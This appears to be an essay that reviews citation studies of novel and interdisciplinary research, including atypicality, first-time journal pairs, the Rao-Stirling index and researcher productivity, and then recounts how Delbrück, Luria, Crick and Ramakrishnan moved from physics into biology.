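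The new baseline also changed the main result. Among 1995 papers in immunology and metabolism, conventional papers without tail novelty had the highest rate of top-1% papers. In applied physics, papers with tail novelty and low conventionality had the highest rate. That group also had a higher rate of top-10% papers in applied physics in 1995 than papers with both tail novelty and high conventionality (12.3% against 10.9%), but the order was reversed in 1985 and 2005.

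Scrambling all of science shows whether scientists in general rarely join two journals, while scrambling immunology shows whether immunologists rarely do. The argument about field boundaries depends mostly on the first baseline, and when Bradley and colleagues applied their own method to the whole database, they found the same most successful mix as Uzzi and colleagues. So the result holds for science as a whole, but "nearly universal" seems too strong. Based on these numbers, an immunologist in 1995 who wanted to write a top-1% paper had no reason to add sources that other immunologists rarely combined. Bradley and colleagues covered only three subjects, and they don't claim that their own version of chance is realistic, though they think it fits better.

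### Is an atypical paper an interdisciplinary one?

Only 40.1% of the journal pairs that join different disciplines were atypical, because some disciplines regularly work together. *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* are in different Web of Science fields, but Uzzi and colleagues give the pair a score of 3,386, which makes it extremely conventional. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research*, also from different fields, have an atypical score of −121. About 8% to 9% of the pairs within a single field were atypical too.

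This makes the hit rates harder to use as evidence for step 1, because crossing between fields by a familiar route raises a paper's conventionality score. The figures would be the same whether many or almost none of the highly conventional hits had crossed fields this way.

Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, argue nearly the opposite, that the atypicality indicator mostly measures interdisciplinarity. They studied 230,854 articles published from 1985 to 2005 in eight journals of the American Physical Society. They identified fields by the subject codes that physicists give their papers, which are more precise than journals. They compared the indicator with standard measures of interdisciplinarity, such as the number of disciplines a paper cites and how far apart those disciplines are.

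Fontana and colleagues found that the indicator of atypical combinations was highly correlated with a measure of interdisciplinarity, and that both had the same relationship with citations. They consider this a serious fault, because new research and interdisciplinary research are different. For example, giant magnetoresistance, a breakthrough that won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics, came out of work in atomic physics, while laser-based precision spectroscopy, honored in 2005, combined materials science, chemistry, optoelectronics and other areas. The indicator also missed a number of papers connected with Nobel Prizes and others that experts had chosen as milestones.

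Their more basic objection is that counting what a paper combines leaves out how it combines it. Diamond and graphite are both carbon and differ only in how the atoms are bonded. Similarly, two papers could cite the same journals but put the ideas together differently, and one might be far more original. A method based only on reference lists can't detect that difference.

Fontana and colleagues disagree with Uzzi and colleagues less than it seems. Fontana's team compared whole papers within physics, mostly across its branches, while the 40.1% refers to single pairs of journals across all of science. More interdisciplinary papers can be more atypical even if most interdisciplinary pairs of journals are ordinary. Atypicality and interdisciplinarity also both depend on the distance between the cited sources, so some correlation is built in.

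A novelty indicator that really measures interdisciplinarity is a problem for policymakers who want to fund original work. But it is useful for step 1, which is about joining fields and doesn't require the result to be new. If Fontana and colleagues are right, the hit rates are better evidence that joining fields goes with success than that originality does. However, their sample comes entirely from physics journals, so it provides little evidence about joining physics and medicine, for instance.

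### Journals cited together for the first time

A rare pair of journals may still have occurred hundreds of times before. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter test, counting only pairs that had never occurred in any reference list since 1980. They studied research articles from 2001 and followed their citations for 14 years.

They also measured how hard each new pair was to make. Two journals that have never met may still have neighbors in common, meaning other journals that scientists cite together with each of them. Suppose that in the previous three years, researchers cited journal A 3 times with journal C, never with D and 5 times with E, and cited journal B 6 times with C, twice with D and 3 times with E. The similarity between A and B is the cosine of the angle between these two lists of numbers:

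similarity = (3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) ÷ (√(3² + 0² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 33 ÷ 40.8 ≈ 0.81

The difficulty of a pair is 1 minus the similarity. Here it is 0.19, because A and B have many neighbors in common. A pair with no common neighbors has the maximum difficulty of 1. A paper's novelty is the sum of the difficulties of all its new pairs. To exclude trivial pairs, Wang and colleagues left out the less cited half of all journals and counted a pair only if someone used it again within three years.

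One of their examples is a 2004 paper in *PLOS Biology* by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a device for slicing tissue inside an electron microscope. The microscope could scan the surface of a block of tissue, shave off a thin slice and scan the next layer, which made it possible to trace the connections between nerve cells automatically. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and 9 of those pairs were new. It scored 8.99, almost the maximum for 9 new pairs.

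All nine new pairs combine *Nature Materials* with journals in neuroscience, cell biology and physiology. Materials science and neuroscience are distant fields, but *Nature Materials* only began publishing in 2002, so no earlier paper could have cited it, and the journal's age probably accounts for some of the novelty. Fontana and colleagues point out more generally that a new specialized journal creates new pairs even within its own discipline. In their physics data, they found that the measure mostly reflected the structure of the citation network and did not distinguish novel papers well from others.

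Wang and colleagues (2017) use a cleaner example in the journal version of their paper. In 2001, Peter Klein and his co-workers discovered how valproic acid, an old drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts in the body. They connected existing knowledge of the drug with separate findings about an enzyme that regulates genes, and showed that the drug blocks the enzyme. Other researchers had found that substances with this effect could stop cancer cells from multiplying, so the discovery also led to many studies of valproic acid as a cancer drug. This is the kind of link Darden and Maull describe, in which one body of work supplies an answer that another lacked. Only 9 of the 861 journal pairs in Klein's paper were new, about 1%, which would be too few to give the paper tail novelty on their own.

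In their working paper, Wang and colleagues found that only 11% of papers made any new pair, and more than half of those made just one. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its subject category. They then compared papers from the same category, adjusting for the number of references, the number of authors and whether the authors came from different countries.

The odds that a highly novel paper would reach the top 1% by citations were about 40% higher than for a paper with no new pair, or roughly 14 in 1,000 papers instead of 10. Highly novel papers also had 16.8% higher odds of being in the top 10% instead of the middle 80%, and their odds of being in the bottom 10% were higher by almost exactly the same amount. The figures from Uzzi and colleagues did not show what happened to unusual papers that did not become hits, and this result suggests that more of them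 than usual went almost unread.

The citation advantage of highly novel papers came entirely from other fields. Wang and colleagues counted a citation as coming from a paper's home field if the citing paper shared a subject category with it. Highly novel papers were no more likely than others to be among the most cited in their home field, but their odds of being among the most cited in other fields were 62% higher. Papers with smaller amounts of novelty were slightly less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in their home field.

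Papers that join fields clearly benefit in part from having a second audience, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers started out behind in their home field and caught up only later. If they had only gained extra readers, we'd expect them to do as well at home as other papers. Wang and colleagues read the delay as resistance from established researchers. Those researchers might also be right that the papers aren't very good by the field's standards, and citation counts can't settle which is true. Highly novel papers also inspired successful work elsewhere. Their odds of being cited by a top-1% paper were 26% higher than those of ordinary papers with the same number of citations.

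The basic findings held when Wang and colleagues excluded multidisciplinary journals and when they adjusted for Uzzi and colleagues' measure of atypicality. Several of these findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, but Web of Science covers those areas too thinly to show whether the pattern is absent there.

### Slow recognition and disruption

Novel papers also take longer to succeed. In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited 1%. They moved ahead in the fourth year, and their lead kept growing through year 14. Moderately novel papers, those with at least one new pair but a novelty score below the top 1%, took nine years to gain a significant lead. The paper by Denk and Horstmann did not reach the most cited 1% in biology until 2012, eight years after it appeared.

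Novel papers also appeared in less prestigious journals than similar papers without new pairs. The journal impact factor, which is the average number of citations to a journal's articles from the previous two years, was about 18% lower for highly novel papers. Journal prestige does not explain the delay in citations, because novel papers in leading journals were also slow to collect them. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors who want to raise their journal's impact factor have a reason to reject such work.

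This complicates step 3 of the argument, which depends on what counts as research success. Based on these figures, training an AI system to earn as many citations as possible within two years would teach it to avoid first-time combinations. Using ten-year citation counts instead might teach it to seek them out, but training would be very slow.

Some of the most important papers may do more than attract citations. They may replace the work that came before them. Researchers estimate this with a disruption score, which depends on what later papers cite:

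disruption = (papers citing only the new paper − papers citing both it and its sources) ÷ (papers citing the new paper, its sources or both)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. A positive score means that scientists have mostly stopped going back to the earlier work, and a negative score means that they treat the new paper as an addition to it.

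Evans, Wu and a co-author found that atypical papers are nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to disrupt science in this sense, but that the disruption takes ten years or longer. When a paper combines ideas from two distant literatures, later researchers may find it easier to cite that paper than to read both. Combining existing ideas could also make a paper less disruptive, because it gives people a reason to keep citing the earlier work.

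The delay also affects the hit rates in the table. After eight years, highly novel papers have had time to overtake ordinary ones, but their lead is still growing, so the table may understate how well unusual papers eventually do. But Uzzi and colleagues measured atypical pairs, Wang and colleagues measured new ones, and Fontana and colleagues found that the two indicators often identify different papers as novel, so the 14-year results may not apply to the papers in the table. Counting the same papers' citations again after 15 or 20 years would test this directly.

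## Distance between fields and the impact of interdisciplinary papers

An unusual combination of journals doesn't always join distant fields. Other researchers have therefore measured how many fields a paper draws on and how far apart those fields are, and compared both with its citations. Some find that papers joining more distant fields are cited more, some that they are cited less, and several that papers with a moderate amount of mixing are cited most.

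### Variety, balance and disparity

Citation studies usually define interdisciplinarity as the diversity of the fields in a paper's reference list. Diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of fields the paper cites, balance is how evenly its references spread over them, and disparity is how different the fields are from each other.

The best-known measure that combines all three is the Rao-Stirling index. *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) credits the original formula to Rao, in 1982, and the division of diversity into these three parts to Stirling. For every pair of fields, one multiplies their shares of the references by the distance between them, and then adds up the results:

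Rao-Stirling index = sum over all pairs of (share of field i × share of field j × distance between i and j)

Each pair of fields counts twice, once in each order. The distance between two fields is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their citation patterns, so it is close to 0 for fields that cite much the same literature and close to 1 for fields that cite almost none of the same literature.

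Two invented papers each have ten references, with five in geology, three in a second field and two in a third. The distances between the fields are also invented.

| | Near mix | Distant mix |
|---|---|---|
| Other fields cited | Palaeontology (3), oceanography (2) | Immunology (3), economics (2) |
| Distance from geology to the field with 3 references | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Distance from geology to the field with 2 references | 0.2 | 0.8 |
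| Distance between the two other fields | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Variety | 3 | 3 |
| Balance (1 = perfectly even) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Disparity (average distance) | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Rao-Stirling index | 0.14 | 0.54 |

For the near mix, the index is 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.136. For the distant mix, it is 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.538, about four times as high.

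A paper with nine references in geology and one in economics has an index of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.144, almost the same as the near mix. The index hardly distinguishes a paper that draws steadily on neighboring fields from one that cites a distant field once. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) makes the related objection that the formula can't separate three concepts with only two factors, the shares and the distances, because variety and balance are both included in the shares.

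### Distant pairs and their averages

The main evidence that distance helps comes from *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015). The study used a map of science that sorts about 25,000 journals and other sources into 554 subdisciplines and gives each subdiscipline a position. Two subdisciplines form a pair when a paper cites both. From 9.2 million papers published between 2000 and 2012, the study kept the 80,997 pairs that at least 30 papers cited.

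They scored each pair twice, once relative to each subdiscipline, because citation habits differ between subdisciplines. As an invented example, suppose papers citing ophthalmology receive 10 citations on average, papers citing astrophysics receive 20, and papers citing both receive 15. The pair then scores 1.5 relative to ophthalmology and 0.75 relative to astrophysics. Across all pairs, this gives 161,994 scores. Of the pairs, 69.9% did better than expected relative to both subdisciplines, 26.8% relative to one, and 3.3% relative to neither.

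Larivière and colleagues then ranked the pairs by distance on the map and divided them into ten groups of similar size. The table shows seven of these groups.

| Mean distance on the map | Mean score | Median score | Above expectation on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (nearest group) | 1.26 | 1.20 | 62.4% |
| 58 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 70.5% |
| 96 | 1.51 | 1.38 | 69.7% |
| 141 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 71.2% |
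| 162 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 70.2% |
| 182 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 71.0% |
| 205 (farthest group) | 1.72 | 1.50 | 73.0% |

The mean rises with distance across all the groups, but the median hardly moves over the last four, so a typical pair at that range gains almost nothing from extra distance. A few very highly cited pairs pull up the mean. The highest-scoring pair, at 27.53, is research on child abuse and research on leukemia. Papers that cite both are probably broad surveys of public health, which people cite for reasons that have little to do with any link between the two subjects.

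Papers also count very unequally in these averages, because a paper that cites two subdisciplines contributes one pair, while a paper that cites twenty contributes 190. The overall mean of 1.54 therefore doesn't imply that interdisciplinary papers receive 54% more citations than expected.

The figures for whole papers are more modest. Papers that cited a single subdiscipline, 17.2% of the total, received 0.66 times the average number of citations for their subdiscipline and year. Papers that cited two or three were also below average, those that cited four were about average, and only those that cited five or more, 41.2% of the total, were above it. If citing more than one subdiscipline makes a paper interdisciplinary, more than 80% of all papers are interdisciplinary, and over a third of those are in the below-average groups.

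The advantage of distance also varied by discipline. In the humanities, distant pairs scored about twice as high as near ones, and in the social sciences they scored 42% higher. In chemistry, brain research, infectious diseases and the medical specialties, the difference was 3% or less. Larivière and colleagues suggest that citation habits explain part of this variation, since a humanities paper that cites medicine is likely to receive more citations than other humanities papers.

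### The inverted U

Larivière had reached a more cautious conclusion a few years earlier, using a simpler measure. In *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) took 750,743 papers from 2000 and calculated the percentage of each paper's references that went to other disciplines. A chemistry paper with 12 references to chemistry and 8 to other disciplines scores 40%.

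For science as a whole, they found no clear relationship between the share of a paper's references outside its own discipline and its citations. In every discipline, though, papers with less than 5% or more than 95% of their references outside the discipline received fewer citations than those in between, and fewer of them reached the top 5%. Between those extremes, citations rose with outside references up to about 60% in biology, clinical medicine and psychology. In biomedical research, they fell as outside references increased.

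Larivière and Gingras used physics papers to test whether citation habits could explain this. Physics papers with at least half of their references in biomedical research, where the average paper received about 29 citations, scored 1.26 times the average for their specialty. Those with at least half in mathematics, where the average paper received about 4, scored 0.54. A physicist who draws on mathematics may be doing equally good work, but mathematicians give fewer citations.

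Citation habits don't explain everything. The average chemistry paper received more citations than the average physics paper, yet physics papers that relied mostly on chemistry scored only 0.84. Larivière and Gingras conclude that a rigorous test would compare papers with the same mix of references.

Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, measured the three parts of diversity separately. They studied 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science, and atomic, molecular and chemical physics. After adjusting for field, country, international collaboration, and the number of authors and institutions, they detected no relationship between the Rao-Stirling index, which combines the three parts, and citations over five years. However, citations rose with variety and fell with balance and disparity.

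The effects are fairly small. For a paper with average citations, the coefficients imply that an increase of one standard deviation in variety is associated with roughly 17% more citations. The same increase in balance is associated with about 9% fewer citations, and the same increase in disparity with about 5% fewer.

All three relationships were also curved, rising at first and then falling. The peak for variety was at about 18 subject categories, and the median paper cited 8, so most papers were below the peak. For balance and disparity, most papers were past it. The most cited papers took a small share of their references from several other fields, mostly ones close to their own. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call this proximal interdisciplinarity, and contrast it with distal interdisciplinarity, which takes a large share of references from distant fields.

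They suggest that distant combinations may fail more often because people from distant fields have trouble understanding each other and working together, or that the work may be good but readers may not be able to appreciate it. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why distance helps in one study and hurts in another

The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. If a cell biology paper has 39 references to cell biology and one to economics, Larivière and colleagues record a distant pair, just as they would if the references were split evenly. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues record the lopsided split as low balance. Uzzi and colleagues found that papers did best when they combined familiar sources with a few unusual ones, so a few distant references may account for some of the gains that Larivière and colleagues mapped.

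The results also depend on what a study adjusts for. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found a very slight positive correlation between disparity and citations, but the relationship became negative once they adjusted for factors such as the number of authors. Larivière and colleagues did not adjust for these factors.

Another difficulty is that variety depends partly on the length of the reference list. A paper can't cite 15 fields with 10 references, and papers with long lists tend to collect more citations regardless of variety. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between variety and the number of references. Their results mostly held when they added a rough adjustment for very short and very long lists, but the effects of variety and length are hard to separate.

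James, Rodriguez and Miller (2025), in *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential*, report from more than 15 million papers that a broader and more diverse knowledge base goes with more citations in every field. But they measure that base by the number of references, so a paper with 100 references to one specialty counts as broader than a paper with 20 references to ten fields. Their database also didn't mark document types, so the papers with the longest reference lists, which had by far the most citations, probably include many review articles. The study is good evidence that papers with longer reference lists get more citations, but it isn't evidence about crossing fields.

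The measured effect also depends on how long citations are counted. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, counted citations over 13 years and found that they rose with variety, fell with balance, and rose with disparity at a diminishing rate. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues report that the same study found negative effects of variety and disparity over three years. Their own five-year window may therefore have been too short to capture the citations to papers that combine distant fields, which would fit the slow recognition of papers with first-time journal pairs. The two teams also built their measures differently, so the window may not fully explain why their results differ.

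Patent citations offer a measure of impact that doesn't depend on scientists' citation habits. *Interdisciplinary research and technological impact* (Ke, 2020) tracked patent citations to biomedical papers published over 18 years. Papers with more variety and balance were more likely to be cited by a patent, but greater disparity, meaning more distance between the fields, could cancel out both advantages. Among papers cited by at least one patent, however, the number of patent citations rose with disparity. Work that joins distant fields therefore seems less likely to be useful to inventors, but more useful to them when it is.

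The results on variety and balance are the firmest for step 1 of the argument. Most of these teams found that papers drawing on more fields do better, and that papers split evenly among fields do worse, though Ke's patents are an exception to the second finding. So the claim that the best research joins fields holds for papers that keep one main field and borrow from several others, but much less for papers divided evenly among fields.

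The effect of distance is harder to judge, partly because step 1 is about the most successful research. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used the logarithm of citations, which reduces the weight of extreme successes, so their result mostly describes ordinary papers. If distance makes outcomes more variable, a typical distant paper could do slightly worse than average while more of the very best papers came from distant combinations. The rising mean and flat median on the map fit this, as do Ke's patent results, but none of these studies has shown it directly for top papers.

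### The cost to the researcher

Citations per paper are also a poor guide to whether crossing fields is worth the effort, because they leave out how long each paper took. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015) studied 854 scientists at 52 university-industry research centers and about 32,000 of their articles. It measured each scientist's interdisciplinarity by averaging a version of the Rao-Stirling index over their papers. A 10% rise in interdisciplinarity went with 7.7% fewer papers over a career and 6.9% more citations per paper. Multiplying the two (0.923 × 1.069) gives about 0.99, so a scientist's total citations would hardly change.

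Leahey and colleagues compared each scientist with themselves in different years and found that people published fewer articles in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary. That rules out fixed differences between people, such as talent or temperament, as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that crossing fields caused the drop.

*Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) traces the lost productivity mainly to the early stages, when authors plan, coordinate and carry out the research. One scholar who had trained in a second field told Leahey that moving between philosophy and mathematics was "a bit of a stretch of the brain." These difficulties come from human learning and teamwork. An AI system that has already learned the literature of many fields might avoid some of them, in which case the human figures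 would understate how much it could gain from crossing fields, but data on scientists can't test that.

For young researchers, the pattern depends on the field. Unger, Erhard and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance*, studied 4,003 physicists and 4,097 psychologists who earned doctorates at US universities between 2008 and 2012. They measured diversity by the subjects of the journals in which each person published during the first six years. They conclude that interdisciplinary work helps young physicists and hurts young psychologists, but the separate measures show a more mixed picture:

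| One standard deviation more of | Citations, physicists | Citations, psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | about 8% more | about 50% more |
| Balance | almost 30% fewer | almost 30% fewer |
| Disparity | no detectable change | about 10% fewer |

Psychologists gained far more from variety than physicists did. In both fields, people who divided their work evenly between subjects did clearly worse than people with one main subject. The result for variety is uncertain because people who publish more papers also cover more subjects, and because the result changed when Unger and colleagues defined the early career differently.

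Newer work on teams has similar results. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* (2025) measures co-authors' expertise by the subject headings of their earlier articles. Impact fell as a team's expertise became more balanced and more disparate, while greater variety first lowered impact and then raised it. *The value of interdisciplinary exposure* (2026) is more favorable, linking more diverse universities to higher-impact doctoral dissertations. But it measures impact as citations divided by downloads, which can rise because fewer people download the dissertation. A student at a diverse university may also work in only one department.

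### Attempts that leave no paper

All these studies start from published work, so they miss research that was never published. Henrich Greve, commenting on the article by Leahey and colleagues, points out that people tell stories of the great successes of interdisciplinary research and forget those who tried and failed. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues name two such failures at the Rockefeller Foundation, the Human Biology Program of the mid-1920s and the Human Ecology Program of the early 1940s.

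Citation studies leave out projects that never produce a paper, and counting those projects could reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects within one field produce 80 papers, of which 5%, or 4, become hits. Another 100 projects that join distant fields produce only 50 papers, of which 6%, or 3, become hits. In a citation study, the papers joining distant fields would look better, but a researcher would have a better chance of a hit by starting a project within one field.

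The productivity figures from Leahey and colleagues partly reflect failed attempts, because an abandoned project leaves a gap in a scientist's list of papers. If productivity really falls by only 7.7% for a 10% rise in interdisciplinarity, failed attempts can't have drastically reduced the output of the scientists in the study. But the sample includes only scientists with at least one publication, and Unger and colleagues required at least two papers after the dissertation, so both studies miss anyone who tried to join two fields, published nothing and left research.

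## Physicists who moved into biology

The best-known researchers to change fields are the physicists who moved into biology from the 1930s onward. They helped found molecular biology, which explains heredity and other processes of life through molecules such as DNA. People who believe that top scientists ignore field boundaries often cite them, and several of them left detailed accounts of how they changed fields.

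Darden and Maull's definition of a field suggests what to look for in these accounts. A physicist who becomes a biologist might bring a technique or a sense of what counts as a good explanation, or might choose a problem that biologists had overlooked or given up on. They have to learn everything else.

### Max Delbrück and the phage group

Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist in Göttingen and wrote his thesis on how two lithium atoms bond. The physicist Niels Bohr got him interested in biology. According to his biography on the Nobel Prize website, he took a job in Berlin in 1932 largely because he hoped to learn biology from the research institutes there. From about 1934, a small group of physicists and biologists met privately, and their meetings led to a 1935 paper on mutations and the nature of the gene. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky did the experiments, and Delbrück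 did the theory.

In 1937 Max Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship to study fruit flies with Thomas Hunt Morgan's group. He failed almost at once because the geneticists' terminology had become so specialized that he couldn't understand the papers they gave him (Harding's 1979 interview, *Max Delbrück*).

He then met Emory Ellis, a physical chemist who was studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis had a few dozen pipettes and petri dishes, and had isolated his phage from Los Angeles sewage. Each phage spread over a dish covered with bacteria makes a hole about a millimeter wide by the next morning, so anyone can count the phages by eye. Delbrück was amazed that one could do such simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology."

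Delbrück learned Ellis's method quickly, and they soon had new results. But this was five years after his move to Berlin and six years before his most famous paper. When his fellowship ended, he lived for several months on money borrowed from friends, then taught physics at Vanderbilt University, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on research.

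Delbrück skipped part of the retraining. He told Harding that he had never learned chemistry or biochemistry and hadn't wanted to take the time. He thought biochemists could go on describing reactions between small molecules forever without finding out how a gene copies itself. He was partly right, but understanding the gene turned out to require chemistry too. In 1943 he read a letter in which the bacteriologist Oswald Avery described evidence that DNA could change a bacterium's inherited traits. Many scientists suspected that traces of protein in Avery's samples were responsible, and Rollin Hotchkiss spent years doing the careful biochemistry that strengthened the case for DNA.

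The phage group was a loose circle of researchers around Delbrück, the Italian-born doctor Salvador Luria and the microbiologist Alfred Hershey. From 1941 Delbrück and Luria spent their summers doing phage research at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, and in 1945 they began teaching a course there. Delbrück set an entrance exam to check that students could multiply and divide large numbers. He recalled that only a few of the students became phage researchers, but many more learned to read the literature.

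### The fluctuation test

When phages attack a culture of bacteria, they kill nearly all of them, but a few resistant bacteria often survive and multiply. Biologists had argued since the 1920s about where the survivors came from. Some thought contact with the phage made a few bacteria resistant. Others thought the survivors had already mutated, and the phage killed the rest. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the phage.

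Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, settled the question with statistics. They grew many small, separate cultures, each from at most a few hundred bacteria, then spread a sample from each on a dish with a large amount of virus and counted the resistant colonies.

If resistance arises on contact, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving. The counts should then follow the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

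If resistance arises by mutation, an early mutant passes it on to all its descendants. Suppose a culture ends with N bacteria, and each bacterium has a chance a of mutating in any one generation. The culture had N/2ᵏ bacteria k generations before the end, so on average aN/2ᵏ of them mutated, and each of those has 2ᵏ resistant descendants by the end. In this simplified version of Delbrück's calculation, the mutations of that generation add

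to the mean: (aN/2ᵏ) × 2ᵏ = aN

to the variance: (aN/2ᵏ) × (2ᵏ)² = aN × 2ᵏ

Mutations in every generation add the same amount to the mean number of resistant bacteria, but the variance they add doubles with each generation further back. If one mutation is expected in the last generation, that generation adds 1 to the variance, and the one ten generations earlier adds 1,024. Early mutations are rare, so most cultures will have few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional one will have a huge number.

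Here are the counts from two of their experiments:

| Experiment | Resistant colonies in each sample | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples from one culture | 14, 15, 13, 21, 15, 14, 26, 16, 20, 13 | 16.7 | 15 |
| One sample from each of twenty cultures | 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35 | 11.35 | 694 |

The ten samples from one culture were a control. Their variance is close to their mean, so the counting method added no variation of its own. Across the twenty separate cultures, the variance is about 61 times the mean. Three cultures account for 206 of the 227 colonies, and eleven have none. In a Poisson distribution with a mean of 11.35, a culture with no colonies would occur about once in 85,000 cultures (e^−11.35). *Origins of Molecular Biology*, a Memorial University teaching page, lists these variances and a second pair, 18.2 and 752.1, which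 leads to the same conclusion.

The test also gives an estimate of how often the mutation happens. Unlike the number of resistant bacteria, the number of mutations per culture follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of cultures with no mutation is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of mutations per culture. In one experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, which gives m = 1.10. With 240 million bacteria in each culture, that works out to about three mutations per billion cell divisions.

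In all but one experiment, the counts varied even more than the theory predicted, and a second method, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave a mutation rate about five times as high. Luria and Delbrück traced both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations. They may have been lucky with their bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test* that scientists have since discovered other ways bacteria resist phages, and that a different strain might have given results that were harder to interpret.

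The problem and the basic technique of growing bacteria on dishes came from bacteriology, but the standard of explanation looks much more like physics. Luria had first tried to measure how the proportion of resistant bacteria changed as a culture grew, but his results differed wildly from day to day. Luria and Delbrück realized that one of the two explanations predicted this variation, and they worked out how large it should be, where most people would have tried to get rid of it.

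The idea came from Luria, the doctor, though. He recalled thinking of the test at a faculty dance, while watching a colleague lose money in a slot machine and then hit the jackpot, in an account Robert Robbins quotes in his introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper. Luria wrote to Delbrück, who agreed and sent him the mathematical theory within weeks. Luria had also dabbled in physics in Rome while specializing in radiology, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America. So physics helped, but through a doctor who knew some physics and a physicist who had spent years among biologists.

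### Francis Crick and Venki Ramakrishnan

Francis Crick earned a physics degree in London in 1937 and worked on naval mines during the Second World War. He moved into biology in 1947, at 31, and spent two years studying the insides of cells in Cambridge before he joined a group there that used X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. In 1953, a year before he received his doctorate, he and James Watson proposed the double helix structure of DNA.

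*The genius of the amateur*, an article in Works in Progress, argues that outsiders succeed by reframing a problem rather than by mastering a field's techniques, citing Crick, who brought in ideas from physics and treated heredity as a question about structure and information. That's partly right, but by the time he and Watson worked out the structure of DNA, Crick had spent six years learning, including the mathematics of how a helix scatters X-rays. He also relied heavily on specialists. Watson, a zoologist by training, had been Luria's student and knew why the gene mattered. The key X-ray measurements came from Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist, and another chemist, Jerry Donohue, told Watson and Crick that they were using the wrong chemical forms of two of the DNA bases.

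After finishing a doctorate in physics in 1976, Venki Ramakrishnan spent two years as a graduate student in biology, then joined Peter Moore's laboratory at Yale to study the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins. He later learned X-ray crystallography. His group published a detailed structure of the smaller part of the ribosome in 2000, and in 2009 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Thomas Steitz and Ada Yonath, neither of whom had started out in physics.

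| | Delbrück | Crick | Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Counting phages, learned from Ellis | X-ray diffraction, learned in Cambridge | Neutron scattering, then crystallography, learned after the move |
| Standard of explanation | A simple system and numerical predictions | A molecular structure that accounts for copying | A structure detailed enough to explain how the ribosome works |
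| Problem | How genes copy themselves | The structure of the gene | The structure of the ribosome |
| From the move to the best-known work | 11 years (1932–1943) | 6 years (1947–1953) | 24 years (1976–2000) |
| Main collaborators | Ellis, a physical chemist, and Luria, a doctor | Watson, a zoologist | Moore, a biophysicist |

None of the three made his name with a technique he had already mastered as a physicist. Delbrück thought this was typical. He told Harding that physicists who came with one technique and looked for a biological problem to use it on had been "largely unsuccessful." He advised physicists to become biologists first, find an interesting problem, and then learn whatever techniques it required. He credited his own physics training with his ability to learn the theory he needed, but not with his choice of problem.

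### Where physics misled them

Delbrück had moved into biology in search of a new law of nature, and he didn't find one. In quantum physics, two descriptions of the same thing, such as wave and particle, can both be necessary even though they can't be combined into a single picture. Bohr called this complementarity and thought something similar might hold for life. According to *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics*, Bohr claimed in 1932 that biologists should accept life as an elementary fact, as physicists accept the quantum. Delbrück told Harding that nobody could ever derive the hydrogen atom from classical physics, and that he had hoped the living cell might also require a new point of view.

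The double helix showed how genes could be copied by ordinary chemistry, because each strand can serve as a template for the other. Delbrück thought the discovery was as important as that of the atomic nucleus, and according to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*, he came to believe that biological systems follow the laws of physics and chemistry. In 1978 he still thought that psychology and molecular biology were complementary, although he admitted that nobody could say exactly how.

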